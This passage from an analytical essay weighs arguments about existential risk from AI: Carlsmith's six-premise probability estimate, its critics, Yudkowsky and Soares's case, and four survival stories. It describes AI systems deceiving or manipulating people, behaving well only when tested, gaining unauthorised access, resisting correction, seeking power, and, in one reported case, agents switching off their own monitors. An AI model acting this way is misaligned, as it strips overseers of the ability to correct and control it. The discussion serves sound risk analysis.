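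El Louadi takes sycophancy, models' habit of flattering their users, as a sign of excessive deference and so the opposite of a drive for power. Carlsmith worries that if training teaches a system to win approval, a far more capable version might deceive or manipulate the people whose approval it seeks. Flattery in today's models is compatible with both accounts, so it doesn't show which is correct.

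El Louadi's broader complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from surveillance, unemployment and the concentration of power. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that criticism of the focus on existential risk gets far more attention in the media than in academic work. Such a distraction would be a good reason to spend less time on existential risk, but it doesn't affect whether any step in the argument is true.

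### Whether AI systems would have enough reach

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the claim about reach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise buildings, jobs and production around it. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its surroundings. Hospitals and banks adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that a system would have to work reliably in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that one that followed instructions too literally would fail early.

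This is a good reply to stories in which a clumsy system suddenly runs the world. It is weaker against a system that can recognise a test and behave better during it, because such a system could earn trust it didn't deserve. Slow adoption by hospitals also doesn't limit AI companies, which already use thousands of agents in their own research. Agents can also gain access that nobody gave them, as they did at Hugging Face.

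Carlsmith describes how a misaligned system could gain influence by paying, persuading or threatening people, or by intervening in politics. It might not need force, since it could gain a great deal of power by selling valuable goods and services. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have little advantage over trained people in persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiment in which AI raised more donations than professional canvassers is slight evidence against their view, though persuading someone to donate to charity is different from persuading them to give up access to a server.

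Carlsmith accepts that some obstacles are physical. New technology can require laboratories, workers and experiments, which take time however clever the planner is. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a stronger case against a takeover within weeks than against one over many years. Their argument is least reassuring about gradual disempowerment, because in that scenario the danger comes from adopting AI, and slow adoption only delays it.

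### Whether people would correct the problem

Carlsmith thinks it plausible that people would face increasingly severe failures from misaligned systems, such as systems that steal money or seize infrastructure, and would contain each one. They could respond with product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Similarly, nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power, and societies have held back from cloning people even though someone taking a simple view of the incentives might have expected them to do it.

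He gives three main reasons why this might not be enough:

- If capabilities rise very fast, people have less time to learn from each failure.
- Safer systems may cost more or do less, so careful developers fall behind careless ones.
- A system with long-term goals may behave well until it has a good chance of resisting correction.

Such a system is hard to tell from a reliable one because its inner workings are poorly understood. Even a clear warning might not prompt an adequate response. Carlsmith notes that governments' response to COVID-19 disappointed specialists in pandemic prevention.

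OpenAI's record in 2026 supports both sides. The company missed several warnings before the July attack, then introduced safety cases, published its incidents and shelved a model. Even so, its agents switched off their own monitors in October. Companies can clearly correct their mistakes, but so far they have tended to do so after a failure, which works only if people survive the failure and keep their authority.

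### Why permanence needs its own argument

Sienicki and Sienicki call for separate evidence at each step, including the final, permanent outcome. In their outline, a hazardous process must have real effects, spread widely, defeat attempts to intervene and cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Preservation or recovery must then also fail. They treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment separately, because avoiding one doesn't guarantee avoiding the others.

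Extinction is an especially demanding claim because people live in scattered places and very different conditions, and anyone making the claim has to explain why every group would die. A pathogen that killed 99.9% of the world's population would leave more than eight million survivors. Anyone arguing that the collapse would be irreversible would have to explain why those survivors and their descendants could never rebuild.

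Disempowerment has to be permanent too. Handing decisions to AI systems is reversible as long as people keep the right to overrule them, have something to replace them with and can still change their institutions. The Sienickis' argument therefore provides a useful test for gradual scenarios. Evidence that people delegate more each year would not be enough without evidence that they were losing the means to take decisions back.

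The claim that the harm would be permanent is most plausible for an AI takeover, because a capable AI could keep searching for survivors or blocking attempts to regain control. Harm from misuse is harder to make permanent because a pathogen released by a terrorist group, for example, could not plan ways to defeat the recovery. However, misuse is easier to start, and takeover is the threat model with the least evidence for its early steps.

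### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's report turned the case for a takeover into six premises about the period up to 2070. In April 2021, he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% | 65% |
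| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
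| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%. For comparison, Ord put the risk from unaligned AI over the coming century at one in ten.

By May 2022, Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10%. He said in a talk that he had become more worried, especially about the second to fifth premises, but he gave no new figures for them. Adding ten percentage points to each of those four would be enough to raise the total to 10.4%. Someone who thinks events since 2021 have settled the first two premises could instead set both to 100%, which gives 9.9% with the others unchanged.

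The result depends heavily on the inputs. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and that most of the people he discussed the risk with were already concerned. Some reviewers of his report put the risk at 70% or 80%, and others put it very low.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but people may not estimate them properly. To give a figure for the fifth premise, Carlsmith has to imagine a world where the first four have come true. In that world, safety would probably be hard and people careless. Suppose there is a 50% chance of living in a dangerous world, where each of three steps has a 90% chance of happening, and a 50% chance of living in a safe one, where each has a 10% chance. The chance that all three happen is 36.5%. Multiplying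 the overall chance of each step, which is 50%, gives only 12.5%, because it ignores the steps' tendency to happen together.

The number of premises can also distort the result. Someone who never feels more than 90% sure of anything will get at most 59% from an argument with five premises and 35% from one with ten, even if both describe the same events. Carlsmith replies in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that refusing to divide a claim can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but this is only weak support for the first estimate because he already knew it.

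In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which he thought was far too confident. The 5% also leaves out catastrophes that could happen even if some premises were false, though Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the premises.

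*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the report's framing may push estimates down, because it asks how people could fall into catastrophe instead of how they could reach lasting safety. Suppose lasting safety requires a reliable alignment method, its adoption by every leading company, and governments that keep everyone else from building unsafe systems. If each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, lasting safety has about a 34% chance. The remaining 66% includes futures in which people muddle through for a long time, so it isn't the probability of catastrophe, but the calculation makes the 5% estimate look less cautious.

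Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable and offers them mainly to make disagreement more productive. The calculation succeeds at this because its premises help show where critics disagree. Thorstad's objections mainly concern the third and fourth premises, while Narayanan and Kapoor's mainly concern the fourth and fifth. The 5% estimate deserves much less weight than the breakdown into premises.

### Whether catastrophe is the default

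In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that everyone will die if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly every mental task. They reject the idea that disaster requires a long series of unlucky steps. Their case begins with the opacity of AI systems. They argue that because training sets the weights, developers can't choose a system's goals precisely.

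Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who enjoy sweet food and went on to invent artificial sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence would likewise end up with strange preferences only loosely related to its training. It would have uses for the planet's resources and no special reason to keep people alive. They expect it to defeat humanity but don't claim to know how, just as a beginner can expect to lose to the best chess program without predicting its moves.

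They also think that people get only one attempt at controlling a system able to kill everyone. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but the first system this dangerous will differ from those in ways that matter, and if they fail to control it, nobody will survive to learn from the mistake. Evaluation awareness gives this argument some support, because models that behave well in tests may not do so elsewhere. The argument is weaker if capabilities rise gradually and developers learn to control each generation before building the next.

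The comparison with evolution has limits too. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people can control much of how they build AI. Developers can change the training data, test the results and start again. This approach worked well in the coin experiment, but only because the researchers knew what to change.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, provide a way to compare this view with more hopeful ones. They start from a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these, which gives four survival stories:

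- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that would do it.

Each story has its own difficulty. A technical plateau has to arrive before AI becomes dangerous, and a ban has to hold despite the rewards for breaking it. Alignment has to overcome the training problems that produced reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. Oversight has to keep working for as long as such systems exist, and even a 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year becomes a 63% chance over a thousand years.

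Humanity needs only one story to come true, so the risk is the chance that all four fail. That risk is about 6% if each story has a 50% chance of coming true once the earlier ones have failed, and about 66% if each has a 10% chance. One story can also make another more likely. For example, a temporary ban could give researchers more time to work on alignment and oversight.

Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction applies once someone has built a superintelligence, so only alignment and oversight could still prevent catastrophe. If each had a 50% chance of working, the risk would be 25%. To reach 95%, someone would have to give each only about a 2.5% chance. Opacity alone can't justify figures that low, because not knowing what a system will want is also a reason to doubt confident predictions about what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that very few of the goals a system could have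 are compatible with human survival. But that argument also relies on counting possibilities, so Thorstad's reply to Turner and colleagues, that training doesn't select goals at random, applies here too.
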